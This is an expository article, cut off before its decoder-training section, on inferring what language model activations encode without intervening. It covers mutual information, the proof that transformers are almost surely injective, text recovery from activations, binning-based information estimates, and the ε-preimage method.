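# Inferring what information language model activations encode without intervening on the model

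## Activations, and what it means to read them without intervening

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. To do this, the network computes many intermediate vectors (lists of numbers), called activations. They must carry information about the text, since the prediction depends on the text only through them. It is harder to tell which information a particular activation carries, and finding out is a large part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do.

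An experimenter can study activations in broadly two ways. One is to change an activation during a run and observe the effect on the output. The other is to record the activations without altering the run, then analyse the recordings. Methods of the second kind are observational, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that many of them are older than the field that now uses them.

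### From text to vectors

The studied model (the one whose activations someone wants to read, as opposed to any second model that helps with the reading) works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one such vector for every position in the text and updates it layer by layer. If "pre" is the vector that enters a layer at some position and "post" the vector that leaves it, the layer does two additions:

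mid = pre + attention output

post = mid + MLP(mid)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives these equations but leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, for simplicity. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that applies the same transformation to each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel, and its output is the sum of theirs. For a given position, each head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It then transforms the vectors at those positions, multiplies each by its weight, and sums the results.

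Each component adds its output to the vector without overwriting what is already there. The vector after the tenth layer is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all heads and MLPs in the first ten layers at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. An early layer's contribution can remain in it unchanged until a much later layer uses it.

An activation is identified by its position in the text and its site, the place in the network it comes from, such as the output of one head or the residual stream after one layer. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer with two layers of four heads each to add three-digit numbers. The string "B362+405=767E" has thirteen one-character tokens, so the heads alone produce 8 × 13 = 104 activations on it, each a vector of 32 numbers. A head's output at the equals sign can depend on all the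 digits of both numbers being added, but at the second token it can depend only on "B" and "3", because in these models no position receives information from later ones.

We can write this as z = f(x), where x is the input text, z is the activation, and f is the whole computation from the text to one chosen site at one chosen position. After training, f is fixed, so the same text always gives the same z.

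Looking directly at the 32 numbers (or several thousand, in a large model) reveals little about what an activation encodes, so reading it takes some further method. Barez and colleagues review evidence that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that, to a human, seem unrelated. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual coordinates, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one of them.

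### Information in bits

Information theory gives "carries information about" an exact meaning. Suppose input x turns up with probability p(x). The entropy of the input,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measures in bits how uncertain someone is about x before looking at the activation. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen z. The mutual information is the difference between them:

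I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

If X is one of eight equally likely sentences, built from three two-way choices (Anna or Omar, bought or sold, the car or the house), then H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose the activation Z at some site has one value for the four sentences about Anna and another for the four about Omar. Seeing that value rules out four sentences and leaves four equally likely ones, so H(X|Z) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The activation therefore carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit of information about the sentence.

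We can do the same calculation for a feature, which here means a property of inputs, written as a function that labels each input. (Barez and colleagues instead use the word for a geometric structure in activation space associated with a concept.) Knowing z reduces uncertainty about the feature "who the sentence is about" from 1 bit to 0, so z carries 1 bit about it. Uncertainty about "bought or sold" stays at 1 bit, so z carries no information about it.

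An activation that separated the buying sentences from the selling ones would also carry 1 bit about the input, but a different bit. We can tell what z encodes from which inputs it groups together, but not from the number of bits alone. This is why we are interested in the ε-preimage, the set of inputs whose activations lie within a chosen distance ε of a given activation.

Because z is a function of x, there is no uncertainty about z for someone who already has x. It follows that I(X;Z) = H(Z): the activation carries exactly as many bits about the input as it has entropy of its own. In the example z has two equally likely values, hence 1 bit. Nor can any calculation that starts from z alone end up with more information about x than z had. (A later activation at the same position may well carry more, but only because attention has brought in material from other positions.)

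Mutual information does not depend on how far apart the activation vectors are. If the eight sentences gave eight different vectors, z would carry all 3 bits, even if the four Anna vectors differed from one another only in the sixth decimal place. It also depends on p(x) as much as on the model. If every sentence were about Anna, the two-valued activation would carry no information.

### Observing and intervening

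*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes methods by whether they change the forward pass, the model's run from input to output. Training a classifier on layer-12 activations to predict whether a text is positive or negative leaves the forward pass unchanged, so it gives associational evidence that certain vectors occur with certain labels. Altering an activation during the pass and measuring the effect on the rest of the pass gives interventional evidence.

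The usual interventions test somewhat different things. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run, typically on a slightly different text. If M is some measure of the output, such as how far the right answer outscores a wrong one, the effect of patching is M(normal run) − M(patched run). A large effect means that the output depends on whatever differs between the two vectors. Ablation removes the activation, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to test whether the behaviour persists without it. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation to test whether a shift in that direction changes the model's behaviour. Observational methods test what someone could tell about the input from z.

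For example, the small model GPT-2 completes the standard test sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The observational question is whether one can tell from the output vector of one attention head at the final "to" that the missing name is Mary. The interventional question is whether the model stops predicting "Mary" when the experimenter replaces that vector with the one from a sentence with other names. The name might be recoverable from the vector even if the prediction does not depend on that vector, so a yes to the observational question does not imply a yes to the interventional one.

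Interventions can also miss information that observation provides, which is the better argument for using observation at all. Huang and colleagues trained another small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. Interventions can trace a path from the occurrences of the letter to the answer, but they do not by themselves show whether the vectors along that path encode which letter it is, where it occurs or how many times. To find out, an experimenter has to look at what the vectors encode, or guess and design a separate patching experiment for each guess.

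Some methods feed a recorded activation into a second model. In Patchscopes, which Barez and colleagues describe, the second model can be the studied model itself, running on a new prompt. The prompt might show a few words, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a blank. The experimenter replaces the vector at the blank with the recorded activation. The text the model generates next gives some indication of what the activation encodes.

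Patchscopes is mechanically a form of patching, and it intervenes on the run that reads the vector. But the run on the original text has already finished by then and is unchanged. The result shows how the vector affects the model reading it, but not what the studied model did with it. Barez and colleagues accordingly place Patchscopes among methods that work "without intervening on or decomposing the underlying activation", and it counts as observation for the purpose of interpreting the original run. Running the studied model on newly chosen inputs also counts as observation, because the network computes the new activations as it always does.

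### What can be recovered, what is easy to extract, what the model uses

"The activation encodes the subject's name" can mean at least three things. It can mean that z determines the name, so someone with unlimited skill and computing power could work it out from z. It can mean that the name is easy to extract, for instance with a simple classifier. Or it can mean that the model uses the name, so its output would change if the name were missing from z.

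An activation can determine a feature even if a linear classifier can't reliably read it and the model doesn't use it. Let an activation have two coordinates, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the feature be whether the coordinates differ. The activation fully determines the feature, but no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four cases right. If the next layer multiplies one of the coordinates by zero and no other part of the network uses that coordinate, the model doesn't use the feature, even though an outside analyst can still read it from the activation.

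Real networks give some reason to worry about this last possibility. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026) studied models that carry out intermediate reasoning steps in vectors instead of written words. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a search over several candidate paths at once from such vectors, and had attributed it to the models feeding their own vectors back in as input. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model without that feedback.

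The main observational approaches differ in which of these meanings they address:

- Exact recovery looks for the one input text that produced the activation.
- An inversion decoder is a second model trained to generate inputs from an activation, so that a researcher can see what the inputs with nearly the same activation have in common.
- A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from activations, and it speaks mainly to ease of extraction.
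- The logit lens applies the model's own final step, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, to an activation from an earlier layer, and shows which tokens that activation already favours.
- A verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it, or answers questions about it, in words.

Researchers need a hypothesis to train a probe, because they have to choose a feature and label examples of it. They can train an inversion decoder without one, which is much of its appeal for Huang and colleagues. None of the five methods can show on its own whether the model uses the information recovered.

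### The origin in image networks

Mapping activations back to inputs began well before language models. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, credit earlier algorithms for inverting neural networks from as far back as 1986. Their own contribution was to make the idea work on the deep image classifiers of their day. They took the activation Φ₀ that an image produces at some layer, started from random noise, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

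‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation of the candidate image x and the target. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply.

Since many images may satisfy this about equally well, they generated several for each activation. The reconstructions agree on what the activation has kept about the original and vary in what it has lost. The first few layers preserved the image almost entirely. Reconstructions from later convolutional layers were still recognisable photographs, though increasingly blurred. Reconstructions of a flamingo picture from the deepest layers showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different places and sizes. These pictures nonetheless produced nearly the same activations as the original. At the last layer, the average error was 8.5 percent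 of the typical distance between the activations of two different images.

When Mahendran and Vedaldi considerably weakened the penalty, the activations still matched very well, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". So what an activation appears to encode depends on which inputs we are willing to consider.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network trained to turn activations into images, a forerunner of today's inversion decoders. This network could recover colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the final class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already noted that learned inverses are difficult because there is usually more than one right answer. For text, Huang and colleagues address this by generating many candidates with the decoder,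 then running the studied model on each to measure how close its activation is to the original.

With text, though, there may be only one right answer. Several flamingo pictures can share nearly the same activation, but two different sentences might never produce exactly the same vector.

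## Why an activation almost always identifies its whole input

Different texts almost always produce different activations, even at the last layer, although several parts of a transformer could merge them. Layer normalisation removes a vector's overall size, and attention combines many vectors into one weighted sum. Predicting the next token also usually requires only a small part of the preceding text.

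Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under fairly mild conditions, the map from texts to activations is almost surely injective, which means any two different texts, even ones that differ in a single early token, give different vectors at the last position. The exact preimage of an activation, the set of inputs that produce that vector, then contains only one text.

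### The proof

Write f(x; θ) for the residual-stream vector at the last position of text x, in a model with parameters θ (all the numbers that training adjusts). Normally θ stays fixed and x varies. Nikolaou and colleagues do the reverse. They fix two different texts, x and x′, and look for the parameter settings at which the two collide:

h(θ) = ‖f(x; θ) − f(x′; θ)‖².

The texts collide exactly where h(θ) = 0.

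Every operation in the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so does anything built from them by adding, multiplying, dividing by something that is never zero, or feeding one into another. So h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function that is zero throughout even a tiny region is zero everywhere. So either h is zero for every θ, or its zeros form a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. A point chosen at random on the sheet has probability zero of landing on a given curve.

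To rule out the first possibility, we need only one θ that gives the two texts different activations. If the texts end in different tokens, we can set all the parameters inside the layers to zero, so that no layer adds anything, and give the two tokens different embeddings. The vectors at the last position are then just those embeddings, so they differ. If the texts have different lengths, we can keep the layers at zero and use different position vectors for their last positions. If the texts have the same length and the same last token, they first differ at some earlier position i. We can then set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to position i and copies a number that depends on the token there.

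The vocabulary and the maximum text length are both finite, so there are finitely many pairs of texts. The parameter settings that give at least one pair the same activation therefore form a finite union of sets with zero volume, which also has zero volume. If the initial parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, then with probability one the untrained model gives every possible text a different activation.

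Training then moves the parameters, and could in principle move them onto the collision set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. To create collisions with positive probability, the step would have to squash a region with volume into a set without any. It can only do this where the determinant

det(I − η∇²L(θ))

is zero. (This determinant measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume near θ.) The determinant is itself real-analytic, so the earlier argument applies again, and one setting where it isn't zero suffices. Nikolaou and colleagues take θ = 0. At that point the matrix ∇²L has d eigenvalues equal to w, d equal to −w, and otherwise zeros, where d is the width of the residual stream and w is the distance between the uniform distribution over tokens and the training target. The determinant is therefore (1 −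 η²w²)ᵈ, which is positive because η and w are both below 1. A step of gradient descent can thus stretch and bend the distribution of possible parameters, but the distribution keeps its density, and the collision set keeps probability zero. The same holds after any finite number of steps, whichever training examples go into each one.

### Where the proof does not apply

Someone could easily build a collision on purpose by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, because swapping them would then never change any activation. Random initialisation makes it practically impossible for two embeddings to match by chance.

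The activation function in the MLP must also be real-analytic. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, isn't real-analytic because it has a corner at zero. The proof therefore can't rule out collisions in ReLU networks, though they may not have any. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use real-analytic activation functions.

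The optimiser is a somewhat larger gap. The theorem covers gradient descent on the whole data set or on batches of it, but developers usually train large models with Adam or a related optimiser, which rescales each step using averages of past gradients. There is no obvious reason for Adam to move parameters onto a set with zero volume, but Nikolaou and colleagues did not prove that it doesn't.

The proof depends on how the model encodes position. It assumes that each position has its own learned vector, which the model adds to the token's embedding. Llama, Mistral and many other current models instead use rotary encoding, where position affects the attention weights but not the vectors they multiply. If a text is one token repeated, a head at the second position takes a weighted sum of two identical vectors, with weights that add up to 1, so it gets the same result as at the first position.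 This happens in every head and every layer, so the last activation is the same however many times the token occurs. It is also the same for every θ, which is the possibility the proof has to rule out. Many of these models prepend a special start-of-text token, which prevents this. The collision is a minor case, but it shows that injectivity depends on details of the architecture.

### What finite precision changes

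The proof relies heavily on treating each coordinate of an activation as a real number with infinitely many digits. Injectivity is easy to achieve with numbers that precise. For example, suppose we draw a random real number for every combination of a token and a position, then add up the numbers that belong to a given text. With probability one, no two texts have the same total, so the total identifies the text, even if the text is a novel. That would not be a reason to conclude that the total represents the novel's plot.

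Computers store activations in a fixed number of bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, a residual-stream vector has 4,096 coordinates, and at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible sequences of 3,900 tokens than there are vectors. Some of those sequences must produce the same vector, and the model accepts texts more than thirty times as long.

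Parameters also have finite precision. A computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and a finite set has measure zero, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't settle the question for any actual model. But nearly all of the colliding sequences in the Llama calculation must be gibberish, and we need experiments rather than counting to find out whether any two texts that someone might write collide.

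### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed corpus. They ran models from six families on them and compared the last-position vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion per layer. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The smallest distances that they report for four of the models are:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
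|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

(Elsewhere in the paper the last-layer minimum for Llama is 1.274 and for Mistral 1.136, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude.)

Random sampling could easily miss the pairs most likely to collide, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a targeted search. They took the ten texts whose vectors lay closest to those of other texts, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting vectors. They again found no collisions. For Gemma 3 1B, the search covered more than 343 billion pairs.

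The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only in a few line breaks at the end. This is partly reassuring, because a person would also consider these texts nearly the same.

Another test used texts that call for the same prediction. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia before the same sentence about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, cut off just before "dog". The next word is "dog" whichever passage comes first. In Llama's last layer, the two closest vectors were still 6.2 apart, so the activation evidently depends on the passage even when the passage doesn't change the next word.

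*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions at any layer in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision, or even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

Rounding activations to 4 bits did produce a modest number of collisions (different inputs with the same activation), mostly in deeper layers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* attributes them to the rounding itself. Distances between activations grow with depth, but the rounding step normally grows with the range of the values, so activations that are farther apart can still round to the same values.

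Rounding only the parameters still lets the activations take many values. When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models in 4 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest last-layer distances rose by factors of about 1.5 to 2.1.

### Recovering the text

If only one text can produce a given activation, it should be possible to recover that text. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. It relies on the fact that an activation depends only on the tokens at and before its position.

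Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the unknown text is "ab". The first activation depends only on the first token. When we run the model on "a", "b" and "c" separately, only "a" reproduces the first recorded vector, so the text starts with "a". We then run the model on "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" reproduces the second recorded vector at the second position.

A text of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V therefore takes at most T × V checks. For 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million checks, compared with roughly 10⁹⁴ possible texts of that length. Small errors in the recorded vectors don't change the result. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens after the same beginning. If the error is less than Δ/2, the recorded vector is still closer to the right candidate's vector than to any other candidate's.

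SIPIT treats the unknown token's embedding as a continuous vector, uses gradients to move it towards a better match, and tries the tokens with the nearest embeddings first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per text, compared with about 3,900 seconds when trying tokens in random order. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the algorithm perfectly recovered 50 texts of 10 tokens each after trying about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per token.

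Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that keeps the vector continuous until the search at each position has finished, then chooses a token. On 10-token web texts, the variant recovered 66.9 percent of the texts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. With twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens, the rate rose to 97.5 percent. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 texts and was 27 to 47 times faster.

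With the slower method, one can also tell whether a reconstruction is wrong, and where it went wrong, without having the original text. After choosing a token, Słowikowski and Majewski run the model on it and measure how far the resulting activation is from the recorded one. For correctly recovered texts, the accumulated error stays around 10⁻¹¹. After a wrong token it jumps, and by the end of the text it is about ten orders of magnitude larger.

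Both studies are good evidence that stored activations should be protected as carefully as the text itself, but weaker evidence about what a single activation encodes. If a model's layers did nothing, each vector would contain only its own token's embedding and a position marker. SIPIT would still recover every text perfectly, even though no vector would contain anything about the other tokens. Recovering a text from its last activation alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for it to future work.

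### Predictions identify the input too

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, sketch how to extend the theorem from activations to the model's output, the list of next-token probabilities. The proof is the same, except that the parameter setting that separates two texts' activations must also separate their outputs. They choose the last matrix so that the first token in the vocabulary scores highest after one text and the second token scores highest after the other. So in exact arithmetic, two different texts almost surely lead to different probabilities.

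Hu and colleagues wanted this result for a case in which a model with a hidden instruction, for example to love cats, writes sequences of numbers. If the probabilities identify the input, then with unlimited data the numbers identify the instruction. In practice the data are limited and the instruction is hard to find, but their method found one naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Of the eight other prompt optimisers they tried, one named it in 7 of 20 attempts and the rest never did.

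This extension makes it rather hard to treat injectivity as a sign that a model represents its input. After the fox sentence, the model gives "dog" almost all the probability. If the probabilities also identify the Wikipedia passage before that sentence, they do so through tiny differences among words that the model will almost never choose.

### Why total information cannot tell sites apart

Let X now be the text up to the position of the activation Z. If the map is injective, someone who knows Z exactly has no uncertainty left about X, so H(X|Z) = 0 and

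I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(X).

This holds after every layer, because the layers up to that point are themselves a transformer to which the theorem applies. For the eight equally likely sentences about Anna and Omar, the activation after each layer carries 3 bits of information about which sentence was the input.

The same reasoning also applies outside the residual stream. For the output of a single attention head, it is again enough to find one parameter setting under which two given texts produce different outputs. Sites then differ in which tokens they can depend on, but not in how much information they carry about those tokens.

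The same goes for any feature F that we can compute from the text. Z determines X, and X determines F, so I(F;Z) = H(F). An activation therefore carries full information about whether the text is in French and about whether its number of vowels is prime.

We can also reach this conclusion from the data processing inequality, according to which no processing step can add information about something it has no separate access to. If the model learns about F only through the text, then

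I(F;Z) ≤ I(F;X).

This includes features that the text doesn't fully determine, such as the writer's mood. If the map is injective, an activation carries exactly as much information about the mood as the text does. It can never carry more, and it can't carry less because one can recover the text from it.

Pimentel and colleagues made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), when researchers were training probes to measure how much information about grammar models encoded. They assumed that every sentence has its own representation. The representation then contains exactly as much information about, say, parts of speech as the sentence itself, so measuring that amount would reveal a fact about language rather than about the model. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved something close to this assumption.

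Nikolaou and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, because when a probe fails, the information isn't missing. They are right, but the theorem gives no reason to credit the model when a probe succeeds. The information would have been there even before training, since the theorem also covers networks with random parameters. Similarly, verbalisers may answer questions about a text correctly just by reconstructing it from the activation, so reconstruction is a natural control for them.

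### Estimates depend on the resolution

Researchers have nevertheless published measurements in which the mutual information between a network's input and its layers varies. They get this variation by ignoring small differences between activations, and the results depend on which differences they ignore.

Suppose the activation is a single number. The four Anna sentences give 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the four Omar sentences give 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. A common way to estimate mutual information is to divide the number line into bins and treat all values in a bin as equal:

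| Bin width | Occupied bins | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 0.02 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 1 | 0 bits |

The model is the same in every row. Adding random noise to the activation has much the same effect. Noise far smaller than 0.01 leaves almost all 3 bits, noise of about 0.1 leaves roughly the 1 bit that separates Anna from Omar, and much larger noise leaves almost nothing.

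This was behind a dispute about how neural networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks first gain information about their input during training and then gradually discard it, and they linked this compression to good performance on new data. Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), traced the effect largely to the activation function. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks used a function that flattens out at both ends, so as the weights grew during training, more values fell into the outermost bins. With ReLU, which doesn't flatten out at the top, Saxe and colleagues generally found no compression.

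Goldfeld and colleagues, in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), pointed out that in a network without randomness, the true mutual information is typically constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones. The changes in the binned estimates reflected clustering, as activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. They added noise inside the network so that the mutual information would be well defined and able to change, but this meant studying a different, noisy network.

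For language models, a fixed bin width could easily make information appear to increase through the layers, the opposite of compression. Nikolaou and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 texts, each with 1,000 different next tokens, and measured the smallest distance between the resulting vectors. On average, it rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the twelfth. Bins of the same width would therefore tend to separate more texts in later layers, although the exact information is the same in every layer.

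A more practical approach is to train a decoder and measure how much of the text it can reconstruct. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) did this for several frozen language models, training a second network to regenerate the whole input from the last activation alone and limiting the training to about 24 hours on one H100 GPU. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the decoder got 34.8 percent of tokens right on texts of 16 tokens, 11.2 percent on 64 tokens and 5.3 percent on 512.

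These figures are low for a vector that in principle identifies the whole text. For 512 tokens, the decoder barely beats the 4.7 percent it gets on a small transformer with random parameters. A weak decoder explains part of this, but probably not all. When Badger trained a small transformer to pack its input into one vector, a decoder recovered 33.5 percent of 512 tokens, and a related architecture reached 77 percent. So vectors of this kind can hold much more accessible information than a model learns to put there when trained on next-token prediction.

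Badger also converts the decoder's loss into an entropy ratio, 1 − (loss / loss of a uniform guess), and treats it as the share of the input's information that the vector contains. For the Llama model this is 0.42 at 512 tokens, which sounds much better than 5.3 percent. But a decoder that had only learnt which words are common would also beat a uniform guess, and even the transformer with random parameters scores 0.26. The ratio is therefore closer to a measure of usable information, meaning what a reader with limited abilities can extract, and is not an estimate of mutual information.

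Reconstruction also depends on how varied the texts are. A decoder recovered 72 percent of 16-token inputs from the model BERT on mathematical web pages, which are less varied, and 40 percent on general web text. Badger suggests that length and variety explain why earlier researchers recovered short conversational prompts much more accurately.

A bin width, a noise level and a decoder's training budget each determine, more or less explicitly, which differences between activations are too small to count. The ε-preimage sets this threshold explicitly as a distance, ε, and gives the texts whose activations lie within ε of the given activation, rather than a number of bits.

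## The set of inputs a model represents alike: definition, inference and sampling

The ε-preimage comes from InversionView, the method of Huang and colleagues. Take a query input x̂, for example "John is on leave today.", and the activation ẑ = f(x̂) that it produces at some site. Let 𝒳 be the collection of inputs under consideration, and let D measure the distance between two activations. The ε-preimage of ẑ is then

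B(ẑ, ε) = {x ∈ 𝒳 : D(f(x), ẑ) ≤ ε}.

To build this set, we would run the studied model on every input in 𝒳 and keep those whose activations lie within ε of ẑ. The set is the exact preimage of ẑ when ε is 0, which almost always contains only the query input, and it grows to all of 𝒳 when ε is very large.

Huang and colleagues pair the sentence about John's leave with "John has a cute dog." We can add two sentences about Mary and make up some distances from the query at two different sites:

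| Sentence | Distance at site A | Distance at site B |
|---|---|---|
| John is on leave today. | 0 | 0 |
| John has a cute dog. | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Mary is on leave today. | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Mary has a cute dog. | 0.85 | 0.95 |

With ε = 0.1, the set at site A contains the two sentences about John, and the set at site B contains the two sentences about being on leave. The activation at site A therefore encodes who the sentence is about but not what that person is doing, and the activation at site B encodes what the person is doing but not who it is.

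Exact preimages divide the inputs into separate groups, but ε-preimages can overlap. Suppose three inputs have activations 0, 0.08 and 0.16, and ε is 0.1. The first and third inputs are both in the second's ε-preimage but not in each other's. A feature such as text length may change slightly from each input to the next in such a series. Each ε-preimage then determines the length only approximately.

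A text has one activation per position at any given site, so the comparison needs a position as well. If ẑ comes from the word "leave", it isn't obvious which activation of "My neighbour John has a cute dog." to compare it with. Huang and colleagues compare it with all of them, and count the text as a member if any one is close enough:

B(ẑ, ε) = {x ∈ 𝒳 : D(f(x)ₜ, ẑ) ≤ ε for some position t}.

This can show that a component does the same thing in more than one place. For one attention head in GPT-2, the query activation came from the final "to" of a sentence like the Mary and John example, which ends in "John gave a drink to". In some of the similar inputs, the closest match was at "gave" instead, where the missing name could also come next.

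Under this rule, a longer text has more chances of a close match because it has more positions. Neighbouring positions can also have nearly identical activations, so the closest one may not be the one of interest. Huang and colleagues sometimes fix the position for this reason. No position receives information from later ones, so the words after the matched position can vary freely, and we can't infer anything about what the activation encodes from that variation.

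Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, replace the sharp boundary at ε with weights that can fall off gradually:

P(x; ẑ) ∝ k(D(f(x), ẑ)/ε).

The kernel k turns a distance into a weight. If the weight is 1 for distances below ε and 0 for all others, every input in the ε-preimage gets the same probability and all other inputs get none. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, k(u) = exp(−u²/2), where u is the distance divided by ε. It also gives some probability to inputs outside the ε-preimage. Suppose 𝒳 contains three inputs, at distances 0, ε/2 and 2ε from the query. The first kernel gives them probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent, and the Gaussian kernel gives them 49.6, 43.7 and 6.7 percent.

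### From the set to a feature

Let F be a feature, such as who the sentence is about. The inference from the set to the feature goes like this:

1. Suppose we know the activation only to within ε. Then we know that the input is somewhere in B(ẑ, ε), and nothing more.
2. If the set contains inputs with different values of F, we can't tell which value the input had. F is then not encoded at that tolerance.
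3. If every input in the set has the same value of F, we can tell. F is then encoded at that tolerance, as long as 𝒳 also contains inputs with other values.
4. The later layers of the model respond in much the same way to activations that lie within ε of each other. What we can't tell at this tolerance therefore makes little difference to them either.

The first three steps mostly define "encoded at tolerance ε". The condition in step 3 is necessary because if 𝒳 contained only sentences about John, all the inputs in every set at every site would share that name. Even a constant activation would then appear to encode it.

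Step 4 is an empirical assumption, and I think the least secure of the four.

Luo and colleagues support step 4 by pointing out that later layers compute continuous functions, so similar activations lead to similar results. But continuity guarantees this only for activations that are close enough, and it doesn't determine how close that is. A layer that multiplies its input by 100 is continuous, and it turns a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 1. Without step 4, the conclusion still holds for distances at the site, but not for what the rest of the model can distinguish.

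Steps 2 and 3 need very different amounts of evidence. A single sentence about Mary in the set 𝒳 at site A would refute the claim that the activation there encodes the name. To confirm the claim, we need to know that every sentence about someone else lies outside 𝒳. If we can list all of 𝒳, checking its members is enough. If we only have samples from 𝒳, we also need a separate test, because a deliberate search among sentences about other people can find members that the samples missed.

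When step 2 rules out a feature, the activation may still encode a coarser one. For example, if the set contains sentences about John, Peter and Tom but none about women, the activation doesn't encode the name, but it may encode the gender.

Generalising from one query is also risky. Luo and colleagues give the example of "John is a doctor.", whose neighbours include "Mary is a doctor." and "Alice is a doctor." The site might encode the subject's career, or only whether the subject is a doctor. The neighbours of "John is a teacher." would help to decide. If they include sentences about lawyers and plumbers, the site probably encodes little more than whether the subject is a doctor.

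### Features that always occur together

The inference runs into trouble when two features always occur together. Suppose 𝒳 contains only these four sentences:

- John is on leave today.
- John is on leave this week.
- Mary has a cute dog.
- Mary has an old dog.

If the ε-preimage of the first sentence contains the first two sentences, the activation might encode the name, being on leave, or both. The two features divide 𝒳 in the same way, so inputs that agree on one also agree on the other. Drawing more samples or changing the distance or tolerance therefore won't distinguish these possibilities.

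The remedy is to add sentences that separate the features, such as "John has a cute dog." and "Mary is on leave today.", and see which fall inside the set. This works well if the new sentences resemble the studied model's training data. If they are very unlike it, their activations may be far from all the others for reasons unrelated to either feature.

Tasks built from sentence templates often contain such pairs. For the sentences about Mary and John at the store, Luo and colleagues define an "object" feature, the missing name. They note that one can define it as either the indirect object or the name that appears only once. Both definitions give the same label for every sentence in their data.

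To separate them, we could try "When Mary and John went to Mary's favourite store, John gave a drink to". The indirect object is still Mary, but both names now appear twice. If the activation stays within ε of the original, then by step 2 it doesn't encode which name appears only once.

Every reading therefore depends on which inputs are in 𝒳. Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same dependence with images when they weakened their penalty on unnatural pictures. With text, the decoder's training data often determine 𝒳 without anyone choosing it. Both research groups trained decoders on sentences from the same templates as the task. Such a decoder is unlikely to generate a sentence about Mary's favourite store, so a researcher has to think of it.

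### Training a decoder to find members

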